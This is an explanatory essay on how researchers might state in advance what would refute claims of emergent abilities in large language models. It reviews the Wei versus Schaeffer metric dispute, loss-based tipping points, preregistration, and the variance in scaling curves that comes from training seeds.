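# Pre-stating falsification criteria for claims of emergent phenomena in AI systems

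## What an emergence claim says and what could refute it

A falsification criterion is a result, named in advance, that would show a claim to be wrong. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), such criteria are most needed for emergence claims, which are claims that an ability or behaviour appears abruptly or unexpectedly as a system's size, training time or some other quantity grows. These claims matter because they inform predictions about what the next, larger system will be able to do. They are also easy to get wrong, because an apparent jump can come from the way researchers score the answers, one lucky training run, or a quirk of a single model. One proposed remedy is for researchers to write down their falsification criteria before they see the data.

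### Runs, seeds, scale and metrics

Most emergence claims concern large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Training adjusts the network's many numerical parameters in small steps to improve its predictions. A training run is this process from start to finish. It begins with random parameters and takes the data in random order. A single number, the seed, fixes these random choices, so "ten seeds" means ten independent runs.

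The random seed alone can change when an ability appears during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small networks with identical settings apart from the seed, and the same ability appeared anywhere from step 5,650 to step 7,400.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists three measures of scale: training computation, number of parameters and amount of training data. These usually grow together, but Google DeepMind's model Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher and used about the same computation. Anyone claiming that an ability appears "at scale" therefore needs to specify which measure they mean.

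A metric is a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Some metrics count only perfect answers, so a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores the same as one that outputs nonsense. Others, such as the loss that training reduces, measure how much probability the model assigned to the right answer. These can improve while the model still gets no answers fully right.

### Four claims under one word

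Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that performance stays near random up to a threshold and then rises well above random, and that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted this. These are three separate claims (absence, sharpness and unpredictability), and other researchers use the word for a fourth, about what happens inside the network. Any one of these claims can be true of a model when the others are false.

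**Absence.** The claim is that models below some size lack the ability and models above it have it. A smaller model with the ability refutes it, and Wei and colleagues report such cases themselves. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near random, while Google's later PaLM did better than random with only 62 billion. Better data or a different design may explain the difference, so Wei and colleagues do not claim that any ability requires a specific scale. This caution is prudent, but it leaves an absence claim with little content until the claimant specifies the model family, training data and prompting method it covers. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, warns that if the training data contain material similar to the test, a larger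 model will do better simply because it has more capacity to learn that material.

**Sharpness.** Evidence that a jump is sharp has to come from model sizes between the low and high scores. In one much-cited example, three-digit addition, models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the second, and the example includes no model between them. *Position* argues that intermediate sizes would probably show a smooth climb. Training those models would settle the matter, at some expense. Re-scoring the existing answers with a more gradual metric is cheaper, and critics of the 2022 paper did this. The location of a jump also depends on how one chooses to define it. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where scores on their test first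 rise clearly above the floor, but most of the climb in the figures above comes after that size.

**Unpredictability.** A forecast that somebody dated, fixed and then got right would refute the claim that nobody could have seen an ability coming. Howe supplies one for small networks. The ability in question was induction, roughly the skill of continuing a sequence that has already occurred earlier in the text. A simpler component, which attends to the preceding word, forms first. Howe froze a rule saying that induction would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after this component crossed a set threshold, and then applied it to new runs. The forecast interval contained the actual arrival in 10 of 10 runs of a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. (The fixed interval turned out to be less general than this suggests: halving the learning rate, which sets the size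 of each training step, stretched the gap by a factor of 2.27.)

Wei and colleagues were writing about extrapolation from small models to large ones, while Howe forecast events within a single run, so this result does not refute them. Howe's networks also had only two layers, and researchers already knew which precursor to watch. But the result does show that a claim of unpredictability is incomplete unless it specifies what the prediction is based on and which method is used. The same gap affects a comparison that *Position* criticises. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, whereas some BIG-Bench results were hard to extrapolate even from half. But OpenAI knew its target beforehand and had optimised its training for predictability, which nobody had done for the BIG-Bench tasks.

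**A new internal mechanism.** Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word "emergence" for a stricter sense drawn from the science of complex systems. An engineer can use a simplified description of water, such as its pressure and total mass, to predict how it flows without following each molecule. They call a network's ability emergent when the network has formed similarly simplified internal representations and uses them to perform the task. They don't require the ability to appear abruptly, so a smooth performance curve cannot refute such a claim, nor can a sudden jump establish it.

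The relevant evidence comes from inside the network. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into three checks: whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual weights (the parameters on the network's connections). If researchers disable the proposed circuit and the ability is unchanged, that is evidence against the proposed mechanism. Researchers have never run these checks on most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

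People also call an ability emergent when nobody trained the model for it. To refute that, someone would have to search the training data for anything that could have taught the ability. Outsiders cannot do this for models whose developers keep the data secret. *Position* adds that even for open models, no method yet exists for tracing an output back to the kinds of text behind it.

### Falsification, and where to put the blame

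The demand that people should state what would refute their claims comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a scientific theory has potential falsifiers, meaning possible observations that would show it to be false. The standard example is Einstein's general relativity, which implied a specific shift in the apparent position of stars near the sun, different from the shift implied by Newton's theory. Arthur Eddington measured the shift during an eclipse in 1919. Popper contrasted this with psychoanalysis, where no behaviour would count against the theory. An analyst can cite repression if a man drowns a child and sublimation if he risks his life to save the child.

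Popper also noticed that a bare claim that something exists is hard to refute. Failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. The claim "Some larger model will have this ability" has the same form, because whenever a model lacks the ability, a larger one could still be built.

Refutation faces a well-known problem, which the physicist Pierre Duhem raised and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended to all knowledge. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions, e.g. about the instruments and the background conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics implied, astronomers kept the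 mechanics, rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but no such planet exists, and the error was in Newton's mechanics.

Machine learning has its own example. The Word-in-Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that their largest model did little better than chance on it. This might have counted against the idea that scale alone brings such abilities. The paper offered another culprit: GPT-3 processes text in one direction only, and a model that uses the context on both sides might do better at comparing two passages. Two years later Wei and colleagues could report that PaLM, still without that change, rose above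 chance at 540 billion parameters, having used about eight times GPT-3's training computation. So the change of design was not necessary. (Whether it would have helped at GPT-3's size is a separate matter, which PaLM's result leaves open.)

Popper answered Duhem by allowing a new assumption to rescue a theory as long as the assumption produces new predictions that could fail. The explanation in terms of design was acceptable by that standard, since anyone with enough computing power could have built the other kind of model and tested it. The claim that the model was not yet big enough is harder to judge. It proved correct here, but its defenders could have said the same thing if PaLM had failed, because they had not fixed in advance a model size at which they would concede.

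Committing in advance cannot remove Duhem's problem, but it can limit researchers' freedom to explain away a failed prediction. They can list beforehand the measurement faults that would excuse a failure, and accept no others. A check for these faults is called a validity gate. For example, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, marks each registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable one as a pass or a failure.

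### Finding an idea and testing it

Much of the trouble with emergence claims starts when researchers notice a pattern and write it up, before anyone attempts a refutation. Exploratory research looks through data for hypotheses, while confirmatory research uses new data to test hypotheses fixed beforehand. Science needs both, but it is an error to present exploratory research as confirmatory. *HARKing* (1998) gave this practice its name, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known," which means presenting a hypothesis that the results suggested as though it had come first.

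Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, describe how hindsight bias leads researchers to believe sincerely that they would have predicted what they found. They also explain why this undermines significance tests. Researchers usually treat a result as significant if data at least that extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time with no real effect. This is informative for a single planned test, but someone who looks for jumps in 200 tasks under the same rule should expect about ten by luck alone (200 × 0.05). Unplanned choices add to the problem even if the researcher runs only one test, because different data would have prompted different choices about what to exclude or which metric to use. Statisticians call this the "garden of forking paths".

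*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) as a recurrent trend in the field and suggests that intense competition encourages it. Emergence claims seem especially vulnerable to HARKing, since a typical one begins with someone scanning many curves and picking out those that bend. This is a good way to find candidates, but it is weak evidence that the bend is real.

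The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers make a dated, fixed record of their hypotheses, measures and decision rules before they see the relevant data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that exploratory work in natural language processing can go on without such a record, but the follow-up study that tests the resulting hypothesis needs one. The paper also found that the word "preregistration" hardly occurred in the field's main archive.

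A preregistration can still be too lenient if it lists predictions without saying what happens when they fail. A kill criterion fills that gap by naming a result on which the authors commit to withdrawing or narrowing the claim. Howe registered several and reports that four of them were met. For commercial models, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, similarly asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. It gives full credit only if they also say whether they had registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party.

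### Is the scaling hypothesis falsifiable?

The scaling hypothesis is the broad idea that AI systems become more capable as developers use more computation to train them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the hypothesis contains two claims of very different standing.

Their weak version concerns only loss, the measure of prediction error, on data that the model has not seen in training. It holds that loss falls as a power law in computation:

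L = a · C^k

Here L is the loss, C is the computation, a is a constant and k is a negative exponent, which early studies put between −0.07 and −0.35. With k = −0.1, increasing the computation tenfold multiplies the loss by about 0.79. This version is easy to refute, for example with a loss curve that flattens as computation keeps growing. The two philosophers also find it uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss only to the extent that it correlates with ability.

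The strong version of the hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that it is unfalsifiable in its present form because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. A new skill in a larger model can be counted as support, but the absence of one doesn't refute the hypothesis, since the skill could still appear in an even larger model.

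The argument works against the general hypothesis but has less force against a claim that names an ability, a test and a range of model sizes, since such a claim can clearly fail. Unpredictability is still hard to state this way, because anyone who says exactly when an ability will appear is no longer calling it unpredictable. One solution is to claim that extrapolating from models below a stated size, by a stated procedure, will miss the larger model's score by more than a stated margin. A forecast by that procedure that fell within the margin would refute the claim.

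Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also worry that a test built for humans may not measure the same thing in a machine. Even a precisely worded prediction about "reasoning" could then succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to reasoning. They recommend using several metrics, both linear and non-linear, and preregistering designs, hypotheses and analyses.

Their recommendation leaves open how much advance commitments would help. Researchers could specify in advance the metric, the number of runs, the test between rival explanations, the result that would refute the claim, or the number and kind of independent repetitions in which it must hold up. Which of these commitments would have caught which errors?

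## Fixing the metric in advance: the dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known dispute about emergence is largely about metrics. In 2022 Wei and colleagues catalogued abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large language models. A year later three researchers at Stanford University argued that scoring rules could have produced these jumps. The two sides worked partly from the same published results, and neither had specified beforehand what result would make it concede.

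### The evidence of 2022

Wei and colleagues plotted task scores against the computation used in training and showed eight curves, from five families of language models, that fitted their definition of an emergent ability. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3's scores first rose clearly at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest models in three families did much better.

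To find further cases, two of the authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They used no numerical rule, arguing that any cutoff for "near random" would also be subjective. It would be, but a cutoff fixed before anyone looks at the curves at least applies equally to all of them.

The authors also warned that exact match, which gives a point only if the whole answer is right, could make gradual improvement look sudden. For six tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump, they checked whether the loss on the correct answer was improving at the model sizes where the score was still near random. They said that a flat loss would mean the small models were not getting better at the task as size increased, while an improving loss would mean they were getting better in a way the score did not capture.

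All six tasks had the latter outcome. Wei and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the tasks "are still considered emergent", since the loss gave no straightforward way to predict when the score would rise. This check came close to being a falsification test because it had a named measure and a list of outcomes, but none of those outcomes would have led them to withdraw or narrow the claim.

### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

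In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a small mathematical model. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose that the loss per token follows the power law described earlier, with the number of parameters N in place of computation:

L_CE(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant, α is a negative exponent, and CE stands for cross-entropy, the technical name for this kind of loss. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Reversing this gives the probability:

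p(N) = exp(−L_CE(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As the model grows, p climbs gradually towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model gets everything right with probability

accuracy ≈ p^L

A gentler metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Ignoring missing and surplus tokens, its expected value is

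edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The table shows what these formulas give for an answer of ten tokens.

| Probability of each correct token (p) | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy (p^10) | Expected wrong tokens, 10(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

If these rows were four models of increasing size, a graph of exact-match accuracy would show two models near zero, one at 35% and one at 82%. A graph of wrong tokens for the same answers would show a steady decline from the start. If answers were only one token long, accuracy would equal p and there would be no jump, so the theory predicts that longer answers produce sharper curves.

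Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice. The usual rule gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. On a question with two options, the score therefore jumps from zero to one when the model's probability for the correct option rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The Brier score, a continuous alternative, is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option when there are two outcomes, so the same change would improve it only from about 0.30 to 0.20.

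The size of the test also matters. In the first row of the table, the true accuracy is 0.001. On a 100-question test, a model with that accuracy has a probability of 0.999^100, or about 0.90, of getting every question wrong, and the researcher may then conclude that the ability is absent. The test would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a problem of resolution, because the smallest nonzero accuracy a test can record is one divided by the number of questions. One of the six tasks in the 2022 loss check had only 32 questions.

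The formula p^L depends on the assumption that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Without independence, the average error per token isn't enough to calculate the exact-match score. For example, two models could both get 90% of tokens right on ten-token answers. If the first model's errors are independent, it gets about 35% of answers fully right. If the second gets every token wrong in one answer out of ten and makes no other errors, it gets 90% fully right. A critic who uses the formula to explain a particular jump therefore has to show that it fits the model in question.

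### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues began with arithmetic because earlier papers had used it as a prominent example of emergence. They tested multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's public interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, scores jumped as model size increased when the answer was four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, they found what they describe as smooth, predictable improvement.

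They also generated more test questions and found that all four models scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies. These results are good evidence against a strict claim that the ability is absent, but weaker evidence against the claim that it appears sharply, because the chance of guessing a four-digit answer is tiny. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right may be far above chance and still be useless at arithmetic.

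For the other language models, the team had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that jumps caused by the models should appear under all reasonable metrics, while jumps caused by the scoring should cluster under a few. To detect jumps, they used an emergence score, which divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes. By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. In a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

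The 92% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics. They also re-scored tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grade, and report that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

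Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image processing, which they chose because they knew of no abrupt transitions reported there. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. In another experiment, networks that were gradually improving at classifying handwritten characters appeared to improve suddenly when the metric required several characters in a row to be right.

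These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that any particular jump in a language model arose that way. The paper acknowledges this in its list of limitations, which states that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only "some previously claimed" ones appear to be mirages. The title and discussion section suggest a broader claim, and readers have often taken the paper to be about emergence in general.

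Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the risk of finding jumps by luck grows with the number of tasks, metrics and model families. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which gives some 88,000 combinations in which someone could find a jump (they put the number at about a million). Fixing the metric in advance would cut the number of combinations by a factor of about 40, though researchers would still need to say which tasks and model families they meant to test.

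### Does partial credit measure the ability?

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied on his website in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under a softer metric, but denies that this makes the jumps unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit and thinks any scheme for doing so would be arbitrary.

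Berti and colleagues make the same objection to edit distance. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. If a model answers 2,724, only one digit is wrong, so the edit distance is the smallest possible for a wrong answer, but the answer is off by 7,000. Edit distance measures how similar two strings of symbols are, which isn't obviously the same as skill at arithmetic.

This objection is right about what users want, and it applies to more than sums. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 blog post, compares exact scoring to a hurdle. An athlete's jumping height may increase steadily with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle quickly goes from almost zero to almost certain. The post argues that many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they require a long series of steps to all succeed. Researchers cannot always break such a task into steps before some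 model has solved it, so they may not know which smoother quantity to measure.

But the usefulness of exact answers doesn't settle whether anything abrupt happened inside the model. A sudden rise in the share of fully correct answers could matter a great deal to a company or a regulator even if p had climbed smoothly. The two sides were partly defending different claims, Wei's about the behaviour people care about and Schaeffer and colleagues' about whether the model's underlying skill changes abruptly.

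Wei also makes a stronger argument. He says a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact-match score, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this. If nobody can make that prediction, the jump in the score still comes as a surprise. He also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. A steady improvement in p cannot produce this pattern, because p^L rises whenever p rises. On such tasks, the underlying probability must have fallen before it rose, unless the dip is noise.

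Researchers also disagreed about which metrics counted as gentle. In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues re-scored three tasks with all the metrics that BIG-Bench provides, including some that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. They concluded that exact match did not fully explain the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues later examined two of these partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with one or more reference answers. In their simulations, a slight increase in the error rate per token, such as from 0.05 to 0.1, made both scores fall sharply. One version of BLEU even gives zero to a perfect answer of three words, because it counts matching runs of four words. A commitment to "use a metric with partial credit" would therefore have been too vague. Researchers need to name the metric and work out beforehand how it responds to a small, steady change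 in error.

Schaeffer and colleagues switched the vertical axis to a logarithmic scale to show that accuracy improves smoothly when there is enough test data. On that scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues object that on some of these curves accuracy climbs from under 10% to nearly 100% between the last two models, a large jump on an ordinary scale. They add that even the edit-distance curves are irregular for some answer lengths, and that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only a "qualitative" match between theory and data, without error bounds or statistical tests.

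Berti and colleagues also criticise the emergence score. They say the Stanford team counted a case as emergent only if the score exceeded 100, and they suggest that values between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too. Their example is a family of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. Most people would call that curve a jump, yet its score falls below both cutoffs. This suggests that the formula detects jumps poorly in families with only a few models, and that lowering the cutoff after seeing the results would do little to fix it.

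### Tipping points under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gave the most substantial empirical reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the average prediction error on the training text, instead of model size. A small model trained on a lot of data can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, so loss may be a better measure of how much a model has learned.

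They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested saved copies throughout training on 12 datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. On eight datasets, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems), all three models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then started to improve. The curves of performance against loss were the same for different model sizes.

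Du and colleagues then re-scored the two exam collections with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option showed the same tipping point at about the same loss. The Brier score gave a less clear result, because it also improved before the tipping point. Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement, which could be read as support for the Stanford team, is not progress on the task.

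On four-option questions where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. The score here is the sum of the squared gaps over all four options, so it is 0 when A is right and 2 otherwise. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75 (lower is better). The second score is half the first, although neither model's predictions depend on which answer is right. Du and colleagues conclude that only scores below 0.75 show any knowledge of the answers, and that their models did not score below 0.75 until the loss fell below the tipping point.

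Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks on which the Stanford team had used the Brier score. They suspect that the team divided its scores by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on questions with two options, 0.1875 on those with four and 0.16 on those with five, and only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing. The same graph therefore shows either gradual improvement or a late departure from chance, depending on how one assumes the Stanford team normalised the metric.

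Loss on the correct option can also be misleading, because it can fall simply as the model gets better at producing plausible text, which makes the wrong options more probable too. On the three multiple-choice tasks in the 2022 paper's appendix, for example, the losses on the correct and wrong options fell together and separated only around the scale at which accuracy began to rise sharply. A suitable continuous metric for multiple-choice questions therefore has to compare the right option with the wrong ones.

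Du and colleagues' results refute the idea that continuous metrics always remove the tipping point, but they do not establish everything that people have meant by emergence. The team used continuous metrics on only two of the four datasets, and scored the maths problems by exact match, which is the kind of metric in dispute. Past the tipping point, performance rose gradually, so the curve bends but does not jump. The team found the loss threshold of 2.2 by looking at the curves, and another laboratory could not adopt it directly because loss depends on the training text and on how developers split that text into tokens. A confirmatory test would be to announce that a model of a new size will score at the guessing level on MMLU until its loss reaches 2.2, and then train that model on the same data.

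### How later reviews judge the dispute

Reviews published in 2026 mostly treat the choice of metric as a partial explanation for reported emergent abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that it accounts for some reported cases but not all. The survey cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. One example is a score for how much a model benefits from a longer context, computed by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a passage from the loss on the 500th. This continuous score changes abruptly within a narrow window of training, while the overall loss shows only a small bump.

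Much of this evidence, like Howe's, comes from within single training runs, so it supports the existence of sharp transitions but doesn't validate the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities. Barez and colleagues also say it is still unclear which transitions in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

Berti and colleagues describe two studies that bear more directly on scale. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in how much models of different sizes learned from them, even when they measured validation loss, which is continuous. Sun and Wang (2025) took the opposite approach and analysed two sets of published scores, one for 1,186 models and one for 4,569. They found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is useful evidence against a universal threshold at a fixed size. It says less about jumps within a family, because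 pooling many families that each jump at a different size would also produce a gradual curve. (The survey describes a third explanation as well, in which identical training runs succeed or fail depending on the seed.)

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and cannot yet tell whether new forecasting methods will help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends replacing exact-match scoring with a continuous score where possible, varying the prompts, separating questions by difficulty, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. A claim that survives these checks is stronger, but the advice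 would be better if it also required researchers to choose the continuous score before seeing the curves.

### A forecast made before the result

OpenAI had already made an early commitment of this kind with the GPT-4 forecast mentioned earlier. According to its 2023 technical report, the company registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, before the model finished training. The metric was strict because a program had to pass all the tests for its problem.

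The method was to average the logarithm of the smaller models' pass rates over problems, fit a power law to the result and extend it to GPT-4. The Stanford team's formula suggests why this could work. If accuracy is p^L, then

−ln(accuracy) = L · (N/c)^α

which is again a power law, only multiplied by the length of the answer. An all-or-nothing score that looks abrupt on an ordinary graph can therefore be easy to extrapolate after taking logarithms, provided that the smaller models succeed often enough for researchers to measure their pass rates. No one can take the logarithm of zero.

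That condition limited the forecast. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, according to how the smaller models had done. It reported that the predictions were accurate for most groups. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast. A sudden new ability would be most likely to show up on the excluded problems, so the success doesn't prove that all coding ability is predictable. It does show that performance on an exact metric can be predicted from much smaller models, which partly answers Wei's complaint about surrogates. (Wei's post mentions that GPT-4's loss was predictable on some evaluations, but doesn't mention the coding forecast.) Because OpenAI had fixed the problems, the formula and the date beforehand, it could not have dropped the easiest group after seeing that the prediction was wrong.

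### What each side could have committed to

Wei and colleagues could have attached a criterion to the loss check they ran, such as "If the smaller models assign steadily more probability to the correct answer over the sizes where the task score is flat, we will stop saying that they lack the ability, and claim only that the score rises late under the metric we name." This would have narrowed the claim on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer (modified arithmetic, unscrambling words and transliterating the phonetic alphabet), because the loss was improving at sizes where nearly every answer was wrong.

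On the three multiple-choice tasks, the verdict would have depended on the criterion's wording. A criterion about the loss on the correct option would have narrowed the claim there too. A criterion about the gap between the correct and incorrect options probably would not have, since the gap opened only at about the scale where accuracy rose. The authors could have worked out which wording was better before seeing any data, because that depends on what multiple-choice questions measure.

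The claim of sharpness needed a separate criterion. The authors could have fitted a curve to the loss of the models below the jump, extended it to the larger models, and agreed to drop the word "sharp" for any task where the larger models' loss fell within a stated margin of the curve. In graphs Wei later published, the loss on phonetic transliteration has a large kink, so that task would probably have kept the label. The loss on modified arithmetic is only slightly smoother than the score, so that task could have kept or lost the label depending on the margin, and anyone choosing the margin now would know which side each choice favours.

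The debunking claim also needs criteria fixed in advance, because it is just as easy to make unfalsifiable. Any series of steadily rising scores can be rescaled into a straight line, so "there is a metric under which the jump disappears" is true of almost every jump, including real ones. Schaeffer and colleagues did better, since they used established metrics and derived several predictions from their model. But they never defined "smooth" or "predictable" numerically, so it's unclear how irregular the edit-distance curves had to be to count against their claim.

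For multiple-choice tasks, they could have written: "Our metric is the probability of the correct option. If a family of models stays at chance level over a stated range of training and then rises, we will concede that the jump on that task is not an artifact." Du and colleagues' results would have met that condition for MMLU and C-Eval. This would have refuted the broad claim that emergent abilities disappear under continuous metrics, but not the narrower claim in the paper's list of limitations.

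For arithmetic, the theory makes a prediction precise enough to test. Researchers could state in advance how large a discrepancy would count as failure, estimate p for each model from its errors on single digits, calculate p^L for longer answers, and compare the result with the observed accuracy. The published comparison is only qualitative, and the Stanford team had no model to test between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, the 26-fold range in which accuracy on four-digit addition jumps. GPT-3 came in a 13-billion-parameter version, but OpenAI's interface did not offer it.

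## How many training runs a claim needs

Even with a well-chosen metric, a claim of emergence can rest on a lucky training run. Published scaling curves usually show one run per model size, so each point depends on a single seed. If results vary enough between seeds, the curve can jump at some model size by chance alone.

### One run per size

Suppose a training run either produces an ability or does not, and the chance that it does rises steadily over five model sizes: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see a clean jump if all the models up to some size fail and all the larger ones succeed. This can happen in four ways.

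| Results, from smallest to largest model | Probability |
|---|---|
| fail, fail, fail, fail, succeed | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.085 |
| fail, fail, fail, succeed, succeed | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.198 |
| fail, fail, succeed, succeed, succeed | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.198 |
| fail, succeed, succeed, succeed, succeed | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.085 |

The total is 0.567, so the researcher has a 57% chance of finding a sharp threshold where none exists. In another 41% of cases the results go up and down, and in the remaining 2% all five models agree. If a second laboratory repeats the study and both see a clean jump, they will disagree about its location 71% of the time.

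Training more models of the middle size would quickly expose the problem, because a real threshold would give the same result every time. If each run instead had a 0.5 chance of success, the probability that ten runs would all agree is only 1 in 512.

### Hundreds of runs of the same model

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested whether emergence curves can arise this way in practice. They trained small transformers on two tasks. One was to count from one given number to another, and the other was to add two long numbers and write the digits of the answer in reverse order. The counting models trained on problems of length up to 30 and were tested at length 60, while the addition models trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at 40. The team varied the width and depth of the networks separately. At each size they trained 250 models for counting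 and 200 for addition, changing only the seed.

At many sizes, the addition models' scores had a bimodal distribution, with one cluster of models that solved most of the long problems and another that solved few. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one. The average score and the share of models with an accuracy above 20% rose more gradually, except for a sudden improvement between two and three layers.

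The team also plotted the curves that someone with one run per size might have published. On the counting task, seed 93 gives an abrupt jump and seed 205 gives nearly a straight line. These are the most extreme of 250 curves, so they show what is possible rather than typical. They also don't show that some seeds are "emergent" and others smooth because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the same seed number produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes. Each curve is effectively a series of independent draws.

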